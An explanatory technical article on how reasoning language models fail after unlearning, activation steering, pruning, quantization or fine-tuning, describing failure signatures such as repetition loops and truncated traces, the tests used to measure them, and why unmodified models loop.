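# How reasoning models fail after heavy-handed unlearning, steering, pruning or fine-tuning

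## Reasoning models and the ways they are modified

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of thought before it gives its final answer. Developers and researchers often modify such models after training to make them forget certain facts, use less compute, behave differently or learn a new task. Any of these modifications can damage a model if taken too far. A damaged model often repeats itself, fails to finish, skips its reasoning, produces fragments or invents content.

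In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) took reasoning models that had learned the biographies of fictional authors and used R²MU, an unlearning method, to make them forget the facts about some of those authors. When asked what had inspired the author Kalkidan Abera to write about health, the modified model began with "to be (highest) & arrest them" and continued with blank lines and the words "to become". It never produced the marker that ends the reasoning, so it generated text up to the maximum length without giving an answer. R²MU had this kind of effect on at least 95% of the questions about forgotten authors. Ideally, the model would have said in a short, ordinary sentence that it did not know.

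### How a reasoning model produces text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

Here zⱼ is the score of token j and T is the sampling temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

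Models commonly choose each token by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or by sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used sampling at a temperature of 0.6, drawing only from the smallest group of tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Even greedy decoding can produce different texts from one run to the next when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts differed from that point on.

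Next-token entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, measures how widely a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and about 0.69 when two tokens share it equally. Most tokens in a chain of thought have very low entropy. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and collected over a million tokens. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half of them and above 0.672, roughly that of a coin toss, at a fifth. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning can take a new direction, while the low-entropy tokens mostly completed a word, a formula or a line of code.

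A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, enclosed by two special tokens called the opening and closing thinking tags. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave an ordinary model and a reasoning model the same multiple-choice question about a virus protein. The ordinary model replied in one line that D was correct. The reasoning model restated the question, went over the protein's function, interrupted itself with "wait", closed its trace and then answered D. Traces can run to thousands of tokens, so evaluators set a token budget, which limits how many tokens the model may generate in one response. Nguyen and colleagues mostly used 16,384. If the model reaches the limit before the closing tag, the user gets a trace but no answer.

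Each token position in the model has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, and a final step converts the result into logits. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a disturbance in an early layer can affect everything computed after it. The model's weights are the numbers in its layers that were fixed by training. Its activations are the values it computes for a particular text, including the residual stream. An intervention is a deliberate change to the weights or activations.

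Two tools help to compare a modified model with the original. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of next-token probabilities has moved from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ / Qⱼ)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the original model gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the modified model gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37. Teacher forcing means feeding a model a fixed text and reading its predictions at each position, without letting it generate. Nguyen and colleagues replayed an intact model's finished traces through damaged copies and measured the probability of the closing tag at the point where the intact model had stopped. This makes the comparison exact, but a model under teacher forcing never has to continue from its own mistakes, so it can look less damaged than it does when it writes freely.

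### Five interventions and their doses

Every intervention has at least one setting that controls its strength, which works like the dose of a drug.

Unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data without training the model again from scratch. People use it for private information, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. The usual method is to train the model further on a forget set, which it should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. This training minimizes a forgetting loss plus γ times a retaining loss. R²MU, which Wang and colleagues developed, pushes the model's activations on forget-set reasoning towards random vectors. A further loss term keeps its activations on mathematical reasoning close to the original. Increasing the weight of this term from 0.25 to 1.0 raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems,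 from 40.0% to 84.2%, compared with 86.0% before unlearning. Putting too much weight on suppressing the forget-set reasoning made accuracy drop sharply. The strength of unlearning therefore depends on the relative weights of the loss terms and the length of training. For several other methods, Maccoby and Wang trained for up to five passes over the data and kept the last version whose general usefulness score was at least 0.6.

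Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers find a direction associated with a behavior, often by averaging the activations on texts that show the behavior and subtracting the average on texts that do not. They add this vector v to the residual stream h, so that h becomes h + αv, where the steering coefficient α sets the strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) says the method is attractive because it needs no retraining, but has the weakness that people set α by trial and error. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), a small Llama model's accuracy on two reasoning tests rose with the coefficient and began to fall at 0.5, the largest value tested. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that stronger steering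 made a model's questions fit the requested type better but worsened their fluency and format. Coefficients from different papers are not comparable, because the effect also depends on the length of the vector.

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. Developers prune reasoning models because long traces make them expensive to run. Common methods work layer by layer and need no retraining. They choose sparse weights Ŵ that keep the layer's output close to that of the original weights W on some sample text X, by making ‖(W − Ŵ)X‖² small. Sparsity, the share of weights that are zero, measures how heavily a model has been pruned. Nguyen and colleagues concentrate on sparsities of 50%, 60% and 70%. The choice of sample text also matters, and recent methods for reasoning models use reasoning traces.

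Quantization keeps all the weights but stores them with fewer bits, which saves memory and often time. The dose is the bit width, and fewer bits make a stronger intervention. The error comes from rounding. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, 1.00012 stays almost unchanged in a 32-bit format but becomes exactly 1.0 in both of the usual 16-bit formats. Quantized models commonly use 8 or 4 bits, and 4 bits can distinguish only 16 levels. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) repaired much of the disagreement between two 16-bit formats by recomputing only the model's last step more precisely. When they put every linear layer into an 8-bit format, the same repair recovered only one percentage point of agreement, because the errors now came from throughout the network.

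Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, usually to teach a model a subject, a task or a style. Its strength depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and on the number of updates. Most unlearning is fine-tuning with an unusual loss, so the same settings matter. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on worked examples can extend a model's reasoning patterns but lowers its performance on problems unlike the training data. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can recover some of that performance, but not all of it once the model has overfitted its examples.

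### When an intervention goes too far

Over-intervention is an intervention strong enough to damage abilities it was not meant to affect. The baseline is the unmodified model, tested on the same questions with the same token budget and temperature. For example, Wang and colleagues used negative preference optimization, an older unlearning method, to remove hazardous knowledge from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The unmodified model solved 93.8% of the MATH-500 problems, while the unlearned model solved none, although mathematics was not the target.

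The output about Kalkidan Abera is harder to classify. R²MU was meant to remove the facts about Abera. Wang and colleagues count a trace of irrelevant content as successful forgetting, so the output would pass by their standard. It was still over-intervention, because the model also unintentionally lost the ability to write a sentence or finish a response, and it became less useful on other subjects. Maccoby and Wang scored its usefulness on those subjects at 0.787 before R²MU and between 0.549 and 0.585 afterwards.

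Modified models need to be compared with the originals because unmodified reasoning models also sometimes loop and run out of budget. Sampling adds chance variation, so one response per question is weak evidence of whether a modification caused a failure. It also helps to test a model's abilities directly, not just read its output. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared the coherence of steered models' responses with their accuracy. Responses with the lowest coherence scores were right 30–35% of the time, and those with the highest were right 70–90% of the time. Across individual responses, the correlation was only about 0.3, so incoherent text is evidence of lost ability, but a fluent response can still be wrong.

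### Why a long trace is more exposed than a short answer

A model generates each token from the ones before it, so an early change becomes part of the input for everything later. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the simplest case, in which each step is correct with probability p and the model never corrects an error. All t steps are then correct with probability pᵗ, so the model can complete about ln s / ln p steps with success rate s. If an intervention lowers the accuracy of each step from 99.9% to 99%, the chance that a ten-step answer is entirely correct falls from 99% to 90%. For a 500-step trace, it falls from 61% to under 1%.

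Rounding errors are a good test because they are about as small as a change to a model can be. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve hardware configurations, which differed only in how the machines grouped and ordered their calculations. On AIME problems, the standard deviation of response length across configurations averaged about 9,190 tokens for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and about 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write a trace. Part of that gap is an artifact, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) shows the effect of length within one model. Two ways of running the model had produced different texts for 32% of prompts by the 64th token and for 60% by the 128th.

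A change in a model's output does not necessarily make it worse. Du and colleagues had a small model write programs while running in each of two 16-bit number formats. The two texts were identical in only 26.2% of cases, but both programs passed or both failed in 97.6%. Rounding differences can easily change a reasoning trace, and how much harm this does depends on how the trace continues.

Models can also recover from errors, which the simple formula does not account for. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total over many turns and planted mistakes in the earlier turns. Ordinary models then made more mistakes of their own, but recent reasoning models did not. Those reasoning models were unmodified, so the experiment does not show whether a pruned or steered model would recover as well.

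Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) raise another objection to the formula in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They argue that only about 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that errors at the other tokens become rarer as the text grows. If k of the n tokens are key tokens of this kind, the chance of a correct text is roughly (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where e_key and e_non are the error rates at key tokens and at the rest. If k grows slowly, reliability falls much less steeply than pᵗ implies. Their argument is a synthesis of other people's results, and nobody has yet measured k, e_key and e_non together on one benchmark.

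The entropy experiments of Wang and colleagues also suggest that the harm an intervention does depends on which tokens it affects. Lowering the temperature at uncertain tokens hurt accuracy on AIME, while raising it at near-certain tokens could turn the output into nonsense. An intervention that changes what the model does at a "wait" or a "however" might send the reasoning the wrong way but leave the text readable. One that disrupts the tokens that normally complete a word or a formula might start to make the sentences themselves incoherent.

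## The failure signatures and how each is measured

A failure signature is a measurable defect in a model's output that tends to follow a certain kind of intervention. Work on modified reasoning models describes seven main ones: repetition loops, traces that never finish, traces that end early, empty or missing traces, incoherent tokens, invented content, and correct answers that the model reaches and then abandons. One response can show several of these. For example, a model stuck in a loop usually also runs out of tokens before finishing its trace. The tests for these signatures come from separate papers on pruning, unlearning, steering and fine-tuning, and two tests can give different results for the same text.

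### Repetition loops

A repetition loop is output that keeps restating the same text or step without progress. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (Kim, Takashiro et al., 2026) tested TEAL, a pruning method that switches off neurons whose activations fall below a threshold. When the pruned models handled four problems at a time, a typical response began coherently and then repeated a fragment such as "Wait, no, I." for tens of thousands of characters.

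Loops can also be longer and less exact. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes two that an unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model produced on AIME problems. On a problem about sorting letters into two-letter words, the model kept rederiving the fact that each word is a sorted pair, and eventually repeated only "the word is the pair sorted". On a problem about divisibility, it made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake, several times. The wording of such a loop can change between rounds, which makes it hard to find by comparing text.

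Most tests for loops count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. Pipis and colleagues classify a response as looping if some 30-gram occurs in it at least 20 times. Kim and colleagues use word 4-grams and call a response degenerate if at least 80% of them are repeats. A natural way to compute the repeated share is (N − D) / N, where N is the total number of 4-grams in the text and D is the number of distinct ones.

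Suppose a model writes "so the answer must be eleven" ten times in a row, and treat each word as one token. The text has 60 words and 57 4-grams, but only 6 of the 4-grams are distinct, one starting at each word of the sentence. The repeated share is 51/57, or 0.89, so the 4-gram test fires. It would have fired at the sixth copy, where the share is 27/33, or 0.82.

The 30-gram test does not flag this text. A 30-gram covers five copies of the sentence, and the most common 30-gram occurs only 6 times in ten copies. Each further copy adds one occurrence, so the count reaches 20 at the 24th copy, after 144 words.

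The 4-gram test has the opposite weakness, because it averages over the whole response and can miss a loop that starts late. If a model reasons for 4,000 words without repeating itself and then repeats a short sentence for 12,000 words, the repeated share is about 0.75 and the test does not flag the response. The 30-gram test would detect this loop soon after it began, but it can miss long loops. A loop of 1,000 tokens needs more than 19,000 tokens to produce the same 30-gram 20 times, and many evaluations stop at 16,384.

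Nguyen and colleagues test each paragraph separately. They collect the 8-word n-grams of a paragraph in a set A and those of an earlier paragraph in a set B, and compute the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity between two paragraphs is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either. A new paragraph counts as cyclic if its similarity with any earlier paragraph is at least 0.5, and otherwise as progress. The test can catch a repeated paragraph the first time it returns. It also gives the probability that a paragraph is cyclic when the one before it made progress (loop entry) and when the one before it was cyclic (loop persistence).

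This test detects repetition only when the wording is nearly identical. A 30-word paragraph has 23 8-grams. If the model repeats it with one word changed in the middle, 8 of the 23 change, so the two versions share 15 out of 31 and the similarity is 0.48. Paragraphs of fewer than eight words have no 8-grams, so the test would miss a model that wrote "Wait, no, I." on a new line each time.

All three tests may also detect loops late. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that models start to repeat ideas before they repeat text. It predicts loops with CUSUM, which adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Its evidence comes from arithmetic and recursive reasoning problems, mostly with DeepSeek and Qwen models.

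### Traces that never finish and traces that end early

Non-termination means a model reaches its token budget without closing its trace and answering. The rate depends on the budget, because a trace that needs 20,000 tokens fails with a limit of 16,384 but succeeds with a limit of 32,768. A model that doesn't terminate may be looping, or it may be making slow progress on a hard problem. Nguyen and colleagues therefore repeated some of their tests with a budget of 65,536 tokens to find out whether the models only needed more tokens.

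A trace ends early when the model produces its end-of-sequence token, which marks the response as complete, while it is still reasoning. Like non-termination, this leaves no answer, and evaluators often give both failures the same label. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) calls both "truncated", but it also reports separate counts for one model, Olmo-3-7B, after fine-tuning on chemistry questions. On chemistry, 41.8% of the model's responses had truncated traces, and nearly all of these had hit the token limit (39.8% of all responses). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 55.1% had truncated traces, but only 0.4% had hit the limit. A higher limit might therefore rescue many of the chemistry responses, but almost none of the mathematics ones.

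To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to record why generation stopped, because response length is a poor substitute. Twist and colleagues set a limit of 32,768 tokens for the prompt and the response together, so even a response that was cut off is shorter than that, and a script that looked for responses of exactly 32,768 tokens would find none.

Rates from different papers may not be comparable because the papers may differ in what they count as truncated. Nguyen and colleagues report the share of responses that end before the token limit. Taken literally, that share would include a trace that ended early without an answer, which Twist and colleagues would count as truncated.

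### Empty and missing traces

In an empty trace, the model writes the opening and closing thinking tags with nothing between them, then answers. In a missing trace, a program can't extract any reasoning from the response, for example because it starts with the answer. Both are easy to overlook because the answer may look normal and even be right.

Twist and colleagues call a trace valid if it is complete, is not empty and can be separated from the answer. They class each response's trace as valid, empty, missing or truncated, so the four rates add up to 100%. Their software, ThinkPack, sorts the responses automatically, and it matched their hand labels on all 100 outputs they checked.

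The software that detects missing traces has to account for each model's format. For Olmo-3-7B, the opening tag is part of the prompt, so the model never writes it, and a script that searched the output for that tag would report every trace as missing. The rate of missing traces also has to be compared with the rate before fine-tuning, which was already 42.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the chemistry questions.

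A trace can be valid even if it is poor or short. In one of ThinkPack's examples, the entire valid trace is "2 + 2 = 4." A model whose traces had shrunk from thousands of tokens to one sentence could still have a valid reasoning rate of 100%, so evaluators also need to check trace length.

Twist and colleagues also measure accuracy among the responses with valid traces, which they call Rpass@1. If V is the valid reasoning rate, overall accuracy is:

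accuracy = V × (accuracy with a valid trace) + (1 − V) × (accuracy without one)

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B had valid traces in 73.0% of its chemistry responses, and 39.6% of those responses were correct. The other 27% had truncated traces and none were correct, so its overall accuracy was 28.9%.

If V falls after fine-tuning while accuracy with a valid trace stays high, Twist and colleagues conclude that the model reasons less often but still reasons well when it does. However, hard questions tend to need longer traces, which are more likely to hit the limit, so accuracy could stay high simply because the remaining responses may be answers to easier questions. Nguyen and colleagues partly address this by using only questions that the unmodified model answered correctly, then measuring accuracy among the responses that terminate. Accuracy is also hard to estimate from small samples, and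 Twist and colleagues do not report it when ten or fewer responses have valid traces.

### Incoherent tokens

Some damaged models produce no readable text. After unlearning with R²MU, one model that Maccoby and Wang tested produced a full stop 1,000 times in a row in one response, and a comma and a full stop 517 times in another. They call it reasoning collapse when a trace degenerates into an incoherent stream of tokens.

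Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, needed to remove such output from their steering experiments. They steered models along directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into a large number of more interpretable features. Their filter discards a response that meets any of these conditions:

- It has fewer than five tokens.
- One token occurs more than 15 times in a row.
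- The mean log-probability of its tokens under the unsteered model is below −5.

The evaluator feeds the finished response to the unsteered model under teacher forcing and averages the log-probabilities of its tokens. For a response of n tokens, this mean is (1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). A value of −5 means that the tokens were, on average, about as hard for the unsteered model to predict as a random choice among 148 equally likely tokens (e⁵ ≈ 148).

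The filter would catch the thousand full stops, provided the model produced them as separate tokens. It would probably miss "Wait, no, I." repeated for pages, because that output is long and no single token occurs twice in a row. The unsteered model is also unlikely to assign it a low probability, since models become more confident in continuing a repetition the longer it lasts, as Pipis and colleagues observe. A steering study that relied on this filter alone could therefore include many looping responses in its results. Applying the first condition only to final answers would cause the opposite error, because it would exclude valid multiple-choice answers such as "D".

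### Invented content

Invented content is fluent text that states something false, such as a made-up biography. Counting n-grams does not detect it, because a false biography can be as varied and grammatical as a true one. The evaluator needs the correct answer and a way to compare it with the model's output.

Maccoby and Wang give this job to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge sees the question, the correct answer and the modified model's answer, and picks one of four labels:

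- **Leak:** the answer states the fact that the model should have forgotten.
- **Hallucination:** the answer gives a different fact in its place.
- **Collapse:** the answer is empty, repetitive or gibberish.
- **Refusal:** the response does not answer the question.

One example question is "Who wrote *Crimson Horizon*?", and the model is supposed to forget that the answer is Evelyn Desmet. Naming another writer would be a hallucination, and saying there is not enough information to answer would be a refusal.

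If more than one label fits, the judge takes the first in the order above, so a response that invents a fact and then loops counts as a hallucination, not as a collapse. The published rates for hallucination, collapse and refusal are percentages of the responses that did not leak. For example, gradient ascent, an older unlearning method, has a collapse rate of 46.7% on the smallest forget set. Only 37.5% of its responses there did not leak, so collapsed responses made up 17.5% of the total.

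The collapse label can also cover quite different failures. The judge reads only the answer, not the trace, and is instructed to label an empty answer as collapse. A trace that never closes leaves the answer empty, so sensible reasoning that ran out of tokens would get the same label as output consisting of a thousand full stops. The refusal label is broad too, because it includes off-topic answers.

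To check the judge, Maccoby and Wang had GPT-4o label 100 of the same responses, and the two models agreed on 94%. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the labels depend little on which of the two models assigns them, though both could make the same mistakes.

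### Correct answers that the model abandons

Kim and colleagues show a model pruned with TEAL working out the probability that the product of two dice is a multiple of 5. The model found the correct value, 11/36, then repeated "Wait, 11/36." until it reached the length limit, after 28,560 characters. The response was scored as wrong, the same as one that never reached the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues use two text rules to find such cases. The first, Explicit, looks for the correct answer in a box, where mathematical answers often appear, or after words such as "the answer is". The second, Conclusive, also accepts a sentence that contains a cue such as "thus", "so" or "we get", if the text after its last "is", "equals" or similar expression matches the correct answer. They also record how far into the trace the first match occurs, which shows how much of the budget the model used after it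 had the answer.

Neither rule would match "Wait, 11/36." Both would need an earlier sentence, such as "so the probability is 11/36". Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the rules by judging whether each of 250 traces presented the correct answer as its own result. Its judgments agreed with Conclusive on 96.0% of the traces and with Explicit on 84.8%, so Nguyen and colleagues use Conclusive as their main measure.

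A match proves that the model wrote the correct answer, but not that it had settled on it. A trace with several successive answers may include the right one by luck. Gemini is instructed to ignore values that the model considers and then rejects, but a rule applied to single sentences cannot do this.

### Tests that look inside the model

Two further measures from Nguyen and colleagues can pick up a tendency to loop that may not yet show in the text. For the first, they take a finished trace from the unmodified model and find the paragraphs that begin with words such as "wait" or "hmm", where the reasoning could go forward or back. At each of these points they compare two possible continuations: a repeat of the previous paragraph, and the paragraph that really came next and added something new. They feed the first 32 tokens of each to the modified model and compute:

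Δ = log P(repeat) − log P(progress)

A negative value means that the model is more likely to move on than to repeat itself. An unmodified 7-billion-parameter model averaged −15.3 on AIME problems, or odds of more than 4 million to one against repeating. If the value rises towards zero after an intervention, repetition has become more likely relative to moving on. Like other teacher-forced tests, this one may understate the damage.

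The second measure uses hidden states, the values of the residual stream at a given layer. Nguyen and colleagues have a pruned model continue the same partial trace many times, then separate the continuations that finish from those that run out of tokens. They subtract one group's average hidden state from the other's to get a direction, as in steering, and a new continuation's position along it indicates which group it resembles. The method needs enough examples of both outcomes, so it does not suit a model that always or never finishes.

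### What the tests cost

The tests differ mainly in what an evaluator needs access to. An evaluator who uses a model through a company's interface may see only the text it produces, and some companies also hide the reasoning trace.

| Test | What it needs | Cost after generation |
|---|---|---|
| 30-gram count, repeated 4-gram share | Text | Negligible |
| Paragraph similarity | Text with paragraph breaks | Small; compares each paragraph with all earlier ones |
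| Non-termination and early ending | Text and the reason generation stopped | Negligible |
| Valid, empty, missing and truncated rates | Text and the model's tag format | Negligible |
| Accuracy with a valid trace | The same, plus correct answers | Negligible for mathematics; code has to be run |
| Steering filter | Text and token probabilities from the unsteered model | One pass of that model over each response |
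| Explicit and Conclusive rules | Text and correct answers | Negligible |
| Hallucination, refusal and collapse labels | Text, correct answers and a judge model | One call to the judge per response |
| Preference for repeating (Δ) | Token probabilities and traces from the unmodified model | Two short continuations to score at each chosen point |
| Direction between finishing and looping | Hidden states and sampled continuations | About one GPU-hour per model to build |

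For most of these tests, generating the responses takes far more compute than analyzing them. Twist and colleagues used 256 questions for each measurement, which gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. If every response ran to their limit of 32,768 tokens, one measurement would take over 8 million tokens. A badly damaged model is therefore among those that take the most compute to test, unless the evaluator runs a loop test during generation and stops each response as soon as the test detects a loop.

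## Why reasoning models loop even when nobody has modified them

Unmodified reasoning models also loop, and some do so often. The rate depends on the model family, the kind of question and especially the temperature.

### How often unmodified models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1.0, with a budget of 30,000 tokens. All nine models looped at temperature 0. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32B model in the same family looped in 37%.

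These models were made by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the output of a teacher, usually a larger model. Students can loop far more often than their teachers. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning.

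Most of the models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest third of the problems and 13% to the easiest third. The two Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on the problems they could solve, because they often found the answer and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text".

On coding problems, most responses that run out of tokens are loops. In *SEER*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine reasoning models on three sets of coding problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per response. Of the 3,298 responses that hit the limit, 86.4% were loops by the 30-gram test of Pipis and colleagues. On LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the three sets, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B hit the limit on 52.7% of problems. When Huang and colleagues put an empty reasoning trace in the prompt so that the same model skipped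 its reasoning, it hit the limit on only 1.0%. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger and newer model, still hit the limit on 19.0%.

*Circular Reasoning* introduced LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks chosen because they tend to cause loops. Some require long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places. Others require the model to track many states, as in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked disks. The benchmark separates number loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat. The table shows how often eight of the models looped at three temperatures.

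| Model | Statement loops at 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 | Number loops at 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4% / 44.9% / 3.9% | 30.6% / 17.1% / 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.1% / 37.1% / 2.1% | 30.4% / 19.1% / 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.4% / 36.0% / 2.2% | 21.4% / 14.0% / 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3% / 10.4% / 2.1% | 25.3% / 18.9% / 8.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.1% / 5.4% / 1.3% | 29.6% / 22.0% / 13.4% |
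| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% / 4.3% / 0.9% | 33.4% / 26.4% / 18.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 33.4% / 13.4% / 9.0% | 19.7% / 27.8% / 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (writes no trace) | 1.1% / 0.6% / 0.4% | 50.2% / 24.8% / 18.9% |

Statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, they appeared in 4–45% of responses from open reasoning models, but in less than 3% of responses from other open models. Number loops were common in both groups. One likely reason for the difference is that reasoning traces often go back, for example to restate the problem or start again. Hu and colleagues cite studies that found more recurrent cycles in normal reasoning traces than in the output of base models, which have not been trained to reason or follow instructions.

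Some of the number loops may be correct answers. One sample task asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and the 500-token rule would count it as a loop if each zero is a separate token.

Models also loop far more often on LoopBench than on ordinary questions. At temperature 0.6, none of the twelve open reasoning models in *Circular Reasoning* looped on more than 3 of 30 AIME problems. Nguyen and colleagues used the same temperature for their pruned models, so this result is a better baseline for work like theirs than the 76% that Pipis and colleagues found with greedy decoding.

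### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, while *Circular Reasoning* reports no significant correlation between looping and size. Much of this disagreement comes from what each paper compares. Pipis and colleagues compare models within a family. The statement loop rates in the table also mostly fall with size within a family. At 0.6, the rate falls from 44.9% to 36.0% between the smallest and largest distilled Qwen models, and from 10.4% to 4.3% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models.

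The differences between model families are much larger. Qwen3-8B had far fewer statement loops than the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, so a correlation across all the models mostly reflects how developers trained them. Number loops also became more common as the Qwen3 models got larger. Adding statement and number loops together hides the trend, since the totals for the three Qwen3 models are 29%, 27% and 31%.

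Other evidence on model size is mixed. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed AIME traces for a different kind of loop, in which the model keeps restarting from a point it has already ruled out, and found fewer of these loops in larger models. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked four Gemma 4 models for long lists of facts, such as all 88 constellations. With reasoning on, the 31-billion-parameter model looped in 13 of 64 responses and the three smaller models in 6 of 64 each. With reasoning off, the largest model looped in 1 of 64, fewer than any of the others.

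### Easy steps that make no progress

Pipis and colleagues propose that errors in learning can cause loops through what they call risk aversion. The step that makes progress on a problem may be hard to identify at some point, while an easy step that leads back, such as restating a fact, is always available. If the model hasn't learned which step makes progress, it spreads its probability over several candidates. The easy step can then become the single most probable option, even if the teacher rarely takes it.

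Their Proposition 3.1 states this exactly. Suppose the training data contain n equally common kinds of context. In contexts of kind i, the data take the hard step aᵢ with probability 1 − p and the easy step a₀ with probability p. A learner that cannot tell the contexts apart must use the same probabilities in all of them. The probabilities that fit the data best are:

q₀ = p for the easy step

qᵢ = (1 − p) / n for each hard step

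The proof uses the learner's average training loss, −p log q₀ − ((1 − p) / n) Σ log qᵢ. The weights, p for the easy step and (1 − p) / n for each hard step, add up to 1, so the loss is lowest when each probability equals its weight.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the right step appears in 70% of the training examples. Each of the five candidates is the right one in a fifth of the contexts, so the learner splits that 70% among them and gives the right step only 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. It gives the easy step 0.30, so greedy decoding always takes the easy step. If that step leads back to the same decision, the model loops forever. The same would happen with only three candidates, since each would get about 0.23, which is still less than 0.30.

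Pipis and colleagues tested this by training small transformers, with about 85 million parameters, to find their way through a star-shaped graph. The start node leads to a central node, where five separate paths branch off to five end nodes, one of which is the goal. The model receives a list of the connections, the start and the goal, and writes out a walk. In the training walks, each move goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the center is hard to learn, because every later node has a single way forward.

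The trained model behaved much as the proposition predicts. With greedy decoding, it often moved back and forth between the start and the center, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. When Pipis and colleagues shortened the paths, which made the right choice easier to learn, the loops disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect. An earlier version of the paper gives somewhat different figures because the training code didn't mask the padding at the end of each example.

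The graph is far simpler than a mathematics problem, and evidence for risk aversion in real models comes from only a few traces. One is OpenThinker3-1.5B's trace on a problem about sorting letters into two-letter words. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace just before the final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue it. With greedy decoding, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for a key insight into the problem. GPT-5 found the insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. The student could still produce the insight, but with very low probability.

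### Errors that come back at the same decision

A model can also loop when no step is especially hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each one took one of the five paths at random, followed it to its end, and returned to the start if the end wasn't the goal. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, but small errors made one path slightly more likely than the others.

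Those errors persisted across visits to the center. The most probable path at one visit was also the most probable at the next 80.46% of the time. With greedy decoding, the model therefore kept trying the same wrong path. It visited its most frequent path 11.84 times per walk on average and reached the goal in only 44.43% of cases.

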